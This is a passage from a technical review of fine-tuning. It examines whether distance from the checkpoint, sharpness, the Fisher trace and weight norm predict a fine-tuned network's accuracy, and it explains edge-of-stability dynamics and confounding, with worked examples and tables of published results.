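Staying close to the checkpoint has a separate justification when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data. The checkpoint's features, meaning the signals that reach the output layer, may work for both kinds of data, and fine-tuning can spoil them for the kind it never sees. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only a new output layer. They also tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. The averages cover six ordinary test sets and ten shifted ones:

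| Method | Ordinary test accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A network with three weights shows how the damage arises. Its feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its output is that feature times a weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which makes the feature perfect, but v is new and starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

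Linear probing raises v to 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. As in the two-weight network, very small steps leave v² − b₁² unchanged, here at −1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. b₂ stays at 1 because the fine-tuning data contain no information about it. The fully fine-tuned network is correct whenever x₂ = 0, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. If full fine-tuning had started after linear probing, with v = 2, the loss would already have been zero and no weights would have changed.

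Total distance ranks the two methods in the wrong order in this example. Linear probing moves the weights by 2.00 and full fine-tuning by 1.39, but only full fine-tuning fails on shifted data. Distance gives the right order only if it is measured without the output layer, where linear probing makes all its changes.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features of real networks moved, rather than the weights. As the theory predicts, the features moved more for images like the training images than for shifted ones in nine of ten comparisons. Starting from a linear-probed output layer reduced the movement for images like the training images, by a factor of about 9 with satellite photographs and about 1,000 with sketches.

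They also tested a penalty on how far the feature weights moved during fine-tuning, using a dataset of animal photographs where the shifted test set contains different species. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.0%, while in-distribution accuracy stayed at 97.1%. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which gives the output layer a better starting value, reached 82.6% and 97.8%. The penalty therefore produced about half of that method's out-of-distribution improvement.

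Stopping sooner also shortens the distance, but it did not bring full fine-tuning level with linear probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%. They point to concurrent work by Wortsman and colleagues, who eased the trade-off by averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. An equal average halves the distance travelled, and it can work because no loss barrier separates the two networks.

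The advantage of staying close depends on the quality of the checkpoint and the size of the shift. With a weaker checkpoint, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted animal photographs by 71% to 66%. It also beat linear probing by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10 closely. Pre-trained features matter in language models too. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between how well a linear probe could read a relation from the pre-trained model and how well related knowledge generalised after fine-tuning.

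### Equal distances, unequal changes

Distance gives equal weight to every direction in weight space, but the network's output is more sensitive to some directions than others. In the two-weight network with output abx, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the product ab by 21%, while moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) lowers it by 1%, although both moves cover a distance of 0.14. The bound of Ju and colleagues accounts for this difference by weighting distance by curvature.

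Layers differ in the same way. Neyshabur and colleagues reset one part of a trained network at a time to its starting weights and left the rest unchanged. Resetting some parts ruined the network's performance, while others hardly mattered. They also added noise along the path between each part's starting and final weights, and found that performance was more sensitive to noise in parts nearer the output. The same distance can therefore matter more in a late layer than in an early one, and the total distance doesn't show which layers moved.

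The choice of optimiser also changes the distance. Suppose the gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for each of 99 others. A plain gradient step that lowers the loss by about 0.01 has a length of 0.010, nearly all of it in the first weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so it has to be five times as long, 0.050, to lower the loss by the same amount.

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning have a similar problem, because changes with the same norm can affect a layer's output by different amounts. A rank-1 adapter changes a matrix in only one direction. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the change has a Frobenius norm of 1, an input of length 1 in that direction changes the layer's output by 1. Full fine-tuning could spread a change of the same norm evenly over all 4,096 directions, so that no input of length 1 would change the output by more than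 1/64. The two changes have the same average effect on random inputs, but a trained network's inputs are not random, and training tends to direct an adapter towards the inputs that matter for the task.

Weight decay also affects distance differently in the two methods. In full fine-tuning, if decay alone shrinks the weights of a network with a norm of 100 by 1%, the network travels a distance of 1. In LoRA, decay shrinks only the adapter, which pulls the merged weights back towards the checkpoint, much as L2-SP does. A shorter distance for LoRA may therefore result only from this difference. Distances are easiest to interpret among runs that share a checkpoint, task, optimiser and fine-tuning method, and even then the best distance has to be found by experiment.

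## Do the sharpness and weight norm of a fine-tuned network predict its accuracy?

Neither sharpness nor weight norm has proved a reliable guide to a fine-tuned network's accuracy, although both can be computed without the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from, which is needed to measure distance travelled. Sharpness as usually defined is a poor predictor of how fine-tuned networks rank by test error, and flatter networks often do worse on shifted data. Two newer measures correlate better with the generalisation gap, but the studies that proposed them did not check them against test error when comparing fine-tuned networks.

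### The strong and weak hypotheses

Andriushchenko and colleagues test two hypotheses about flatness. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation across a whole set of networks, which would suggest a possible causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest networks generalise well, but sharp ones may too.

The weak hypothesis can hold even if the correlation is low. Suppose six networks, ordered from flattest to sharpest, have test errors of 8%, 9%, 14%, 8.5%, 13% and 10%. Kendall's coefficient is only 0.33, but the two flattest networks are both among the three with the lowest errors. The weak hypothesis could therefore be enough for a developer who needs just one good network.

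Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and always measured sharpness on the same training examples, because changing either would change the loss surface. Jiang and colleagues had also compared networks of different widths and depths, so their test of sharpness was harder.

### Runs from one checkpoint

The CLIP experiment covers 72 networks: the original and 71 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each network classified ImageNet's test images and several shifted test sets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of them. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

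All the measures are versions of adaptive sharpness. The worst-case version searches over changes to each weight of at most a fixed fraction of its size, such as 0.2%. The average-case version uses 100 random perturbations for each batch of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed both versions on 2,048 training images, with and without logit normalisation, at three radii each. The table gives Kendall's coefficient between sharpness and test error at one radius per version. A positive value means that flatter networks tended to make fewer errors.

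| Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Worst-case, not normalised | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Average-case, normalised | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Average-case, not normalised | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.60 |

If sharpness were unrelated to error, the coefficient for 72 networks would fall between −0.16 and 0.16 about 95% of the time. Across all 12 combinations of version and radius, the ImageNet coefficients ran from −0.21 to 0.20. The highest corresponds to ordering only 60% of pairs correctly.

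On the four shifted sets, 44 of the 48 coefficients were negative. The four positive ones all came from average-case sharpness at its largest radius. A coefficient of −0.67 means the sharper network made fewer errors in about 83% of pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set of the same kind of images as ImageNet, the coefficients were again fairly small, from −0.32 to 0.21, so new test images alone do not cause this reversal.

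Both hypotheses therefore fail for these networks. Sharpness barely predicts how they rank in accuracy on ImageNet, and the flattest network would usually be a poor choice for shifted images. Runs with higher learning rates tended to be flatter and less accurate on shifted images, which may explain much of why flatness went with lower accuracy there instead of higher.

The copies in the BERT experiment all have the same learning rate and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose 50 of the 100 copies at random. The copies scored almost the same on test sentences from MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning, so much of their ranking on those sentences may be due to chance.

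Their scores differed far more on HANS. In its lexical-overlap examples, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second does not follow. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". Error rates on these examples ranged from about 45% to 95%, so there was a lot of variation that sharpness could have predicted. But at the smallest radius of the worst-case measure, no coefficient exceeded 0.04 on MNLI or any of three HANS subsets.

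The average-case measure is not subject to that ceiling and sometimes gave much stronger correlations, mostly in the wrong direction. On the lexical-overlap examples, one coefficient reached −0.58, so the sharper copy did better in 79% of pairs. Doubling the radius weakened that coefficient to −0.16. On another subset, where the second sentence is a complete clause of the first, all six average-case coefficients were positive, from 0.05 to 0.24. Average-case sharpness was related to some of the differences between seeds, but the direction depended on the kind of sentence. Bassi, Ataman and Cho found lower accuracy where the loss was steeper, but they compared languages within a network rather than different networks.

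### Runs from different checkpoints

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested two collections of vision transformers fine-tuned from different checkpoints. For each collection, other researchers had pre-trained checkpoints with 28 combinations of image augmentation, weight decay and dropout, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on ImageNet at two learning rates. One collection contains 56 networks pre-trained only on ImageNet, and the other contains 54 usable networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. The table gives the range of coefficients for ImageNet test error over three radii.

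| Adaptive sharpness | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case, normalised | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Average-case, not normalised | −0.55 to 0.13 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Worst-case, normalised | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.49 to −0.45 |
| Worst-case, not normalised | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.13 to −0.10 |

Normalised average-case sharpness predicted ImageNet test error moderately well in the first collection, where networks with lower sharpness tended to have lower error. This is the best support for the weak hypothesis in these experiments, but the relationship did not hold on all the shifted datasets. Among networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, lower sharpness went with higher error, even though the architecture, fine-tuning data and test images were the same. Validating the measure on one collection would therefore have misled a developer who then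 used it on the other.

Sharpness is an even worse predictor of accuracy when the collections are combined. The networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were more accurate but had significantly higher worst-case sharpness. Choosing the flattest network from the combined set would therefore favour networks with weaker pre-training data.

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, varied the checkpoint in a more controlled way. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates, then continued training from each checkpoint at several rates low enough for it to converge. Both stages used the same images, so the second stage is fine-tuning only in the sense that it continued training at a new learning rate.

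The best checkpoints came from first-stage learning rates slightly too high for convergence. Starting from these checkpoints, every second-stage rate led to about the same accuracy, so there was almost no difference in accuracy for sharpness to predict. Checkpoints from still higher first-stage rates led to less accurate networks, and their accuracy depended more on the second-stage rate.

Kodryan and others had earlier found that, among networks trained at a constant learning rate low enough for training to converge, higher rates gave flatter and more accurate networks. Sadrtdinov and colleagues call the trend "more complex" for networks fine-tuned from the higher-rate checkpoints. A relation between sharpness and accuracy in ordinary training runs therefore may not hold after a second stage of training.

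### Language models and the Fisher trace

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion weights. These models write free text, whereas the CLIP and BERT networks choose from a fixed list of answers. The four fine-tuning datasets came from business customers and were labelled security, leasing, support and docs. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and the runs differed in learning rate and batch size.

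After fine-tuning, each model wrote the final reply in 200 held-out conversations. GPT-5.5, another language model, graded the replies with criteria developed for the customer's task, such as whether support replies followed instructions or leasing replies contained critical errors. O'Neill and colleagues excluded four runs whose output did not stop, leaving 220 pairs of a fine-tuned model and a task.

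They then computed the loss on the same 200 conversations and the Fisher trace on 16 examples from the test data. To combine the four tasks, they standardised each quantity within each model and dataset. They report Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values. Since a higher grade is better, a useful measure should correlate negatively with the grade.

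The loss correlated negatively with quality in all four groups, from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. The correlation had the expected sign in 14 of the 16 combinations of group and dataset. The two exceptions were full fine-tuning of Qwen on leasing and support, where each set had only eight runs with similar losses. The Fisher trace correlated more weakly with quality than the loss did in every group, and its correlation was positive for full fine-tuning of Llama.

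This comparison favours the loss in one respect. A program had revised the datasets' reference answers until they passed the customer's evaluation, and the judge graded the models with the same evaluation. A low loss therefore means that the model gives high probability to the kind of answer that passes. The Fisher trace uses next tokens sampled from the model instead of those in the reference answers, so it does not have this advantage. The loss could correlate less strongly with the judge's grades on datasets with inconsistent or mediocre answers.

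O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the trace adds nothing reliable at equal loss, but the pooled correlations do not hold the loss fixed. Three further comparisons give a more mixed picture:

| Runs compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with losses within 0.01 | Judged task quality | The flatter run won 57–77% of pairs |
| Runs with different numbers of passes through the data | Judged task quality | Correlation of 0.34 with the trace |
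| Runs with different numbers of passes through the data | Instruction-following | Correlation of −0.19 with the trace at fixed loss |
| Eight runs, half with each of two optimisers | Instruction-following | Correlation of −0.71 with the trace |

The pairs are the most direct test of whether flatness helps when the loss is the same. The 77% result, for full fine-tuning of Qwen, is 17 wins out of 22. Guessing would do at least this well about 0.8% of the time, but this was the best of the four groups, and pairs that share a run are not independent. The lowest group result, 57%, is only slightly better than guessing.

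Among the runs with different numbers of passes, however, sharper models scored higher on task quality, so the evidence does not support preferring the flatter run in general. At most, a developer could use the trace to choose between runs with nearly the same loss, and only after checking that it worked for the model and method in question.

The correlation of −0.71 is with a different outcome, namely how much general instruction-following ability survived fine-tuning, as measured by the IFEval benchmark. Each of the four datasets had one run with the AdamW optimiser and one with Muon, a newer optimiser. Muon gave the flatter and better-scoring model each time. With only eight runs, a random order would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The loss had a correlation of −0.36 with the same scores.

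### Rényi sharpness and the shape of the curvature

One response to these failures is that the trace and the largest eigenvalue leave out important information about the Hessian. *Rényi Sharpness* proposes measuring how unevenly the curvature is spread over its eigenvalues. For one layer's Hessian, divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by their sum, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1. Rényi sharpness of order α is

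(1/(α − 1)) × ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α),

where α is any positive number except 1. This is the negative of Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread.

When α = 2, a layer with four weights and eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a Rényi sharpness of ln 0.25 = −1.39. Another four-weight layer, with eigenvalues 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has a Rényi sharpness of ln 0.86 = −0.15, so it counts as sharper. The trace is 4 for both layers, so it does not distinguish them.

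Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves the pᵢ unchanged. Moving a factor between layers with rectifiers changes a layer's Hessian in this way, so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection does not apply to the measure. But eigenvalues of 100, 100, 100 and 100 give −1.39 again, even though a small perturbation raises the loss 100 times as much as before. Rényi sharpness depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, so it is not sharpness in the usual sense of how much the loss rises.

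*Rényi Sharpness* reports a strong and consistent correlation on the same 72 CLIP networks for which adaptive sharpness had failed. The result is hard to compare with the earlier one because of the test's choice of layer, outcome and order α.

The test uses only the last layer's Hessian, on the grounds that a change in a layer's input can have the same effect as a change in its weights. If W is the layer's weight matrix, h its input and A a matrix that alters the input slightly, then W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h. If new images differ from training images in this way, the curvature of a single layer could indicate how well the network will handle them. But the argument applies to any layer, so it does not explain why the last one should be the best choice.

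If a classifier's last layer is linear and the loss is cross-entropy, as is standard for classifiers, that layer's Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs and the predicted probabilities, not on the correct labels. Label smoothing and longer training change the network's confidence on training images, so they can change this Hessian and the training loss together.

The CLIP test used the generalisation gap as its outcome, and training loss is part of that gap. The 71 runs used different learning rates, durations and label smoothing, so they probably fitted their training data to different degrees. A measure that mainly tracks this fit could predict the gap well but test accuracy poorly. The test also included no shifted images, on which ordinary sharpness had done worst.

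The choice of outcome cannot fully explain the better result. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their CLIP comparison with the gap in error instead of the test error, the coefficients changed only slightly. Rényi sharpness may therefore contain information that adaptive sharpness misses. It is still unknown whether that information helps to pick the most accurate fine-tuned network.

*Rényi Sharpness* tries a range of values for the order α and plots the one with the highest correlation. It chooses the radius for the competing sharpness measures from 13 values in the same way. Both sets of correlations are therefore likely to be higher than they would be on new networks. Fixing the order in advance would avoid this problem, and the paper recommends 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum.

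The theory gives limited support for Rényi sharpness as a predictor of the generalisation gap. The PAC-Bayes bound behind it contains the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Rényi sharpness appears only after the proof treats the trace as a constant and replaces part of this logarithm with an upper limit. In six sets of networks trained from scratch, the log-determinant of the whole network's Hessian had a correlation of between −0.20 and −0.61 with the generalisation gap. The bound suggests this correlation should be positive, so it does not explain any success Rényi sharpness has in predicting the gap.

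### Measuring the function instead of the weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid the weights altogether. They measure how much a network's output bends between two inputs. Their program blends two images in varying proportions, runs the network on each blend and fits a polynomial to the outputs. It uses Chebyshev polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, which oscillate more as their degree rises. If the fitted curve is c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + … + c_K T_K, its effective degree is

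|c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + … + K|c_K|,

averaged over many pairs of images. A normalised version divides this by the sum of all the |cₖ|, including |c₀|.

For example, an output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 has c₀ = c₁ = 0.5 and an effective degree of 0.5. Adding a ripple of 0.2 T₅ raises the effective degree to 1.5. Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the effective degree the same, since it is calculated only from the outputs.

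Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on fine-tuned CLIP networks from the same collection. The outcome was again the generalisation gap, here in accuracy. They analysed runs with and without Mixup separately because Mixup, which trains a network on blended images, shifts both the gap and the measures. Among the Mixup runs, effective degree correlated positively with the gap, ordinary and adaptive sharpness correlated negatively, and weight norm correlated only weakly. Effective degree also correlated positively with the gap among the runs without Mixup.

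This agrees with the earlier finding that sharpness is a poor predictor for these networks, but all three studies use the same CLIP runs, so it is not independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result for each measure across several versions, which differ in radius for sharpness and in normalisation for effective degree. As with Rényi sharpness, a correlation with the gap could partly reflect how closely each run fitted its training data. A network that has memorised individual images may change its output more abruptly between them.

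Separate evidence links effective degree to accuracy itself. Zhang and colleagues added it to the training loss as a penalty while fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16, a version of the network that divides each image into smaller patches. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.2% on ImageNet, and from 53.7% to 55.3% on average over five other test sets, four of them clearly shifted. The advantage remained when they averaged the fine-tuned weights with the checkpoint's in different proportions.

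With the penalty, BERT's accuracy on the paraphrase task MRPC rose from 86.7% to 87.7%, but its score on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, rose by only 0.14 points, well within the variation between seeds. Even if penalising a measure improves accuracy, the measure may not correctly rank networks trained without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also note that preferring simple functions can backfire if the simplest features in the data are misleading.

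### Why weight norm has little to add

The weak result for weight norm is unsurprising for runs from one checkpoint. If w⁰ is the checkpoint and d the change made by fine-tuning, the squared norm of the result is

‖w⁰‖² + 2(w⁰ · d) + ‖d‖².

The first term is the same for every run. The last term, the squared distance travelled, is usually tiny in comparison. Differences in norm therefore come mostly from the middle term, which depends on how far the weights moved directly towards or away from zero.

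Weight decay moves the weights towards zero regardless of the data. The AdamW optimiser multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. At η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone shrinks a norm of 100 to 99 after 10,000 steps and to 98 after 20,000. Movement at right angles to the checkpoint barely changes the norm by comparison. Here, ranking runs by weight norm would mostly rank them by learning rate, decay strength and duration, all of which the developer already knows.

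## Is sharpness a cause of good generalisation or a by-product of the training settings?

Like weight norm, sharpness depends heavily on settings the developer chooses, especially the learning rate. If those settings also affect test error, sharpness and test error can be correlated even if sharpness has no effect of its own. This explains many of the contradictory correlations reported in different studies. Methods that deliberately lower sharpness during fine-tuning often improve accuracy slightly, but the lower sharpness may not be the reason.

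### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature is too high for the learning rate. For the loss ½hx², which has curvature h and a minimum at x = 0, each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so x switches sides of the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. If η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x moves further away. The boundary between these two cases is h = 2/η. For a loss with many weights, the largest Hessian eigenvalue λmax takes the place of h.

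Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually reaches this boundary. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. While λmax was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss spiked, but training recovered. From then on, training was in a state they call the edge of stability, where λmax hovered at or just above 2/η while the loss kept falling over longer periods.

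In one run on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with learning rate η = 0.01, sharpness (λmax) rose to the predicted value of 2/η = 200. In another, Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. Sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new boundary of 300. Nothing else had changed, so the learning rate had been limiting sharpness. With extremely small steps, sharpness in a larger image network climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228.

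Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise. When each step uses a random batch instead of all the data, λmax does not settle at a fixed value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim λmax is connected to generalisation.

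### Adaptive optimisers and language models

Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight with large gradients therefore gets a smaller effective learning rate and can tolerate more curvature. To allow for this, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, rescaled the Hessian by the same averages. In full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian usually settled near

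(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η),

where β₁ controls how long Adam remembers earlier gradients. At the common setting of 0.9, this equals 38/η.

The ordinary λmax has no such ceiling under Adam. For a single weight, the rescaled curvature is the curvature h divided by the recent gradient size g. With η = 0.0001 the boundary is 380,000, which the weight reaches when h = 38 and g = 0.0001. The weight then starts to oscillate, which enlarges the gradients. If g doubles, the rescaled curvature halves, and h can rise to 76 before the weight becomes unstable again. Cohen and colleagues observed this cycle at a low learning rate, but at a higher one the instability tended to move the network into a flatter region. Low learning rates therefore still led to sharper networks, but no simple formula gives their λmax.

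Language-model training uses random batches and far larger networks. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested its stability by simulation in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and ran the optimiser at a range of learning rates. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulated weights start to diverge at about the learning rate used in the real run.

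They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs, which used the AdamW optimiser and models with 43 to 787 million weights. The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared after a large enough cut in the learning rate and when the batches were small. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) extends this work to the Muon optimiser.

Sharpness does not rise throughout pre-training either. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), the largest eigenvalues were high after the first update and then fell steeply. But Kalra and colleagues found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2 checkpoints with up to 7 billion weights, using their own measure, critical sharpness.

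Fine-tuning runs are short, often use small batches and usually end with a very low learning rate, so there is little reason to expect λmax to equal 2/η at the end. However, a tendency for higher learning rates to produce flatter networks is enough to confound a comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this tendency among the fine-tuned CLIP networks, using adaptive sharpness instead of λmax.

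### Why the correlation can change sign

When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier from random weights on CIFAR-100 with Adam, higher learning rates produced networks that were flatter and generalised better. Across networks like these, sharpness correlates positively with test error.

In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage features the checkpoint already has. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each at several learning rates and measured how far their internal features rotated away from the checkpoint's. At any given training loss, higher learning rates had caused more rotation. Early in fine-tuning, the rotation from a single step grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the drop in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 2 units and a step of length 2 lowers it by 3. Lowering the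 loss by 6 units then takes either three short steps with a total length of 3 or two long steps with a total length of 4, so the long steps rotate the features more.

If accuracy depends on the damaged features, the high-rate networks are flatter but less accurate, and the correlation is negative. This fits the CLIP results on shifted images. The correlation can be positive or negative even if sharpness has no effect on accuracy.

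Mixing groups of networks can also reverse a correlation. In this invented example, the networks in group B had a better set of training images:

| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% |
| A | 2 | 11% |
| A | 3 | 12% |
| B | 4 | 6% |
| B | 5 | 7% |
| B | 6 | 8% |

Within each group, the sharper network in every pair has the higher error, so Kendall's coefficient is 1. The six networks make 15 pairs. In the six pairs within groups, the sharper network has the higher error, but in all nine pairs that mix the groups, it has the lower error, so the overall coefficient is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

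A developer who chose the flattest of all six networks would get an error of 10%, while the best network has an error of 6%. Choosing the flattest network in group B would give the best one. Even the perfect correlation within a group does not show that sharpness affects generalisation, because the learning rate may differ between the group's three networks and affect both sharpness and error.

### ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10

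Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for this kind of grouping in a controlled experiment. They had considered three explanations for why sharpness predicted so little in their tests on large pre-trained networks: transformers, the size of the datasets, and training that stopped well short of a minimum. They therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error.

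The networks differed in learning rate, in image augmentation (random alterations of the training images), in the use of Mixup and in whether training used SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed 12 versions of sharpness at four radii each. The table gives the range of Kendall's coefficient between sharpness and test error, with 16 values behind each entry:

| Version of sharpness | ResNets | Vision transformers |
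|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Adaptive, logits not normalised | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.68 to −0.07 |
| Adaptive, logits normalised | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

For the ResNets, one form of adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks with the same augmentation and Mixup settings. It did not rank these groups correctly, so the correlation across all the networks was at most 0.30. Changing the radius alone could reverse the sign of the correlation. For one normalised worst-case measure, the correlation went from 0.19 at the smallest radius to −0.52 at the largest.

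For the vision transformers, all 48 correlation coefficients were negative, and there was no strong positive correlation even within groups. Many of these models had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. Sharpness was therefore a poor predictor even with a small dataset and low training error. It was a better predictor for ResNets, but only when the other settings were the same.

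Higher learning rates went with lower adaptive sharpness in both kinds of network, especially within groups, but the learning rate affected test error differently in each. Within the ResNet groups, sharpness may have predicted error largely because it reflected the learning rate, which the developer already knew.

Varying more settings does not necessarily solve this problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation, weight decay all change the amount of random noise in training. A study that varies all four may therefore largely repeat one test of sharpness, even though it appears to run four independent tests.

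### Model size

Size can confound a comparison between checkpoints in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues measured the Fisher trace of nine language models before fine-tuning, six from the Qwen3 family and three from the Llama family, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They also graded the models' answers on their four business tasks. Across the nine models, Spearman's correlation with quality was −0.90 for the trace per weight and −0.35 for test loss, so flatness appeared to be an excellent guide to quality.

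Larger models also gave better answers and had a lower trace per weight, with a correlation of −0.95 between size and trace per weight. Part of this correlation may come from dividing by the number of weights. If every model had the same total trace, the trace per weight would fall as size rose, and the rank correlation would be exactly −1.

To remove the effect of size, O'Neill and colleagues computed a partial correlation, which compares the parts of trace and quality that size does not predict. It was only about −0.15. The usual formula shows how so little can remain. If r is the correlation between trace and quality, s between trace and size, and q between quality and size, the partial correlation is

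(r − sq) / √((1 − s²)(1 − q²)).

With r = −0.90 and s = −0.95, a q of about 0.93 gives roughly the reported result. The product sq is then −0.88, so size accounts for nearly all of r.

Nine models are too few to show that the remaining relation is zero. A partial correlation of −0.15 from nine independent points has a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.62. But the −0.90 correlation alone is not a reason to choose a flatter checkpoint over a sharper one of the same size.

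### A model in which the right measure is known

Even without confounding, it may be unclear which version of sharpness should predict error. Diagonal linear networks, which Declèves and colleagues used to study fine-tuning, are simple enough to work this out. Each input feature has its own copy of the two-weight network, with the coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the Hessian trace at a minimum is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, and λmax is the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for any one feature. Rescaling the weights changes both.

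Andriushchenko and colleagues derived an adaptive version that depends only on the coefficients. The noise on uᵢ has standard deviation ρ√(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|), and the noise on vᵢ has standard deviation ρ√(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). The curvature along uᵢ is vᵢ², so noise on uᵢ raises the loss by

½ρ² × vᵢ² × |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = ½ρ²|βᵢ|.

Noise on vᵢ adds the same amount, so the pair contributes ρ²|βᵢ|. Average-case sharpness is the total over all pairs, which equals ρ² times the predictor's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients).

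Worst-case sharpness concentrates the whole perturbation on the pair where it raises the loss most. For pair i, the rescaled Hessian has rows (|βᵢ|, βᵢ) and (βᵢ, |βᵢ|), and its largest eigenvalue is 2|βᵢ|. The worst perturbation therefore raises the loss by ρ² times the largest absolute coefficient.

Suppose two predictors with four coefficients both fit the training data. One uses a single feature and the other uses all four equally:

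| Measure, divided by ρ² | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case, L1 norm | 3 | 4 |
| Worst-case, largest coefficient | 3 | 1 |
| Average-case, noise proportional to each weight | 9 | 4 |

The single-feature predictor is flatter by the first measure, and the other predictor is flatter by the second. A low L1 norm is a good sign if only a few features matter, but a low largest coefficient is a better sign if many features matter about equally. The right measure of sharpness therefore depends on the true solution, which the developer doesn't know when choosing.

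The last row uses the usual form of adaptive sharpness, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients. This sum is lower for the predictor with four equal coefficients, so even with the standard correction for rescaling, sharpness can be lower for the wrong predictor when the true one is sparse.

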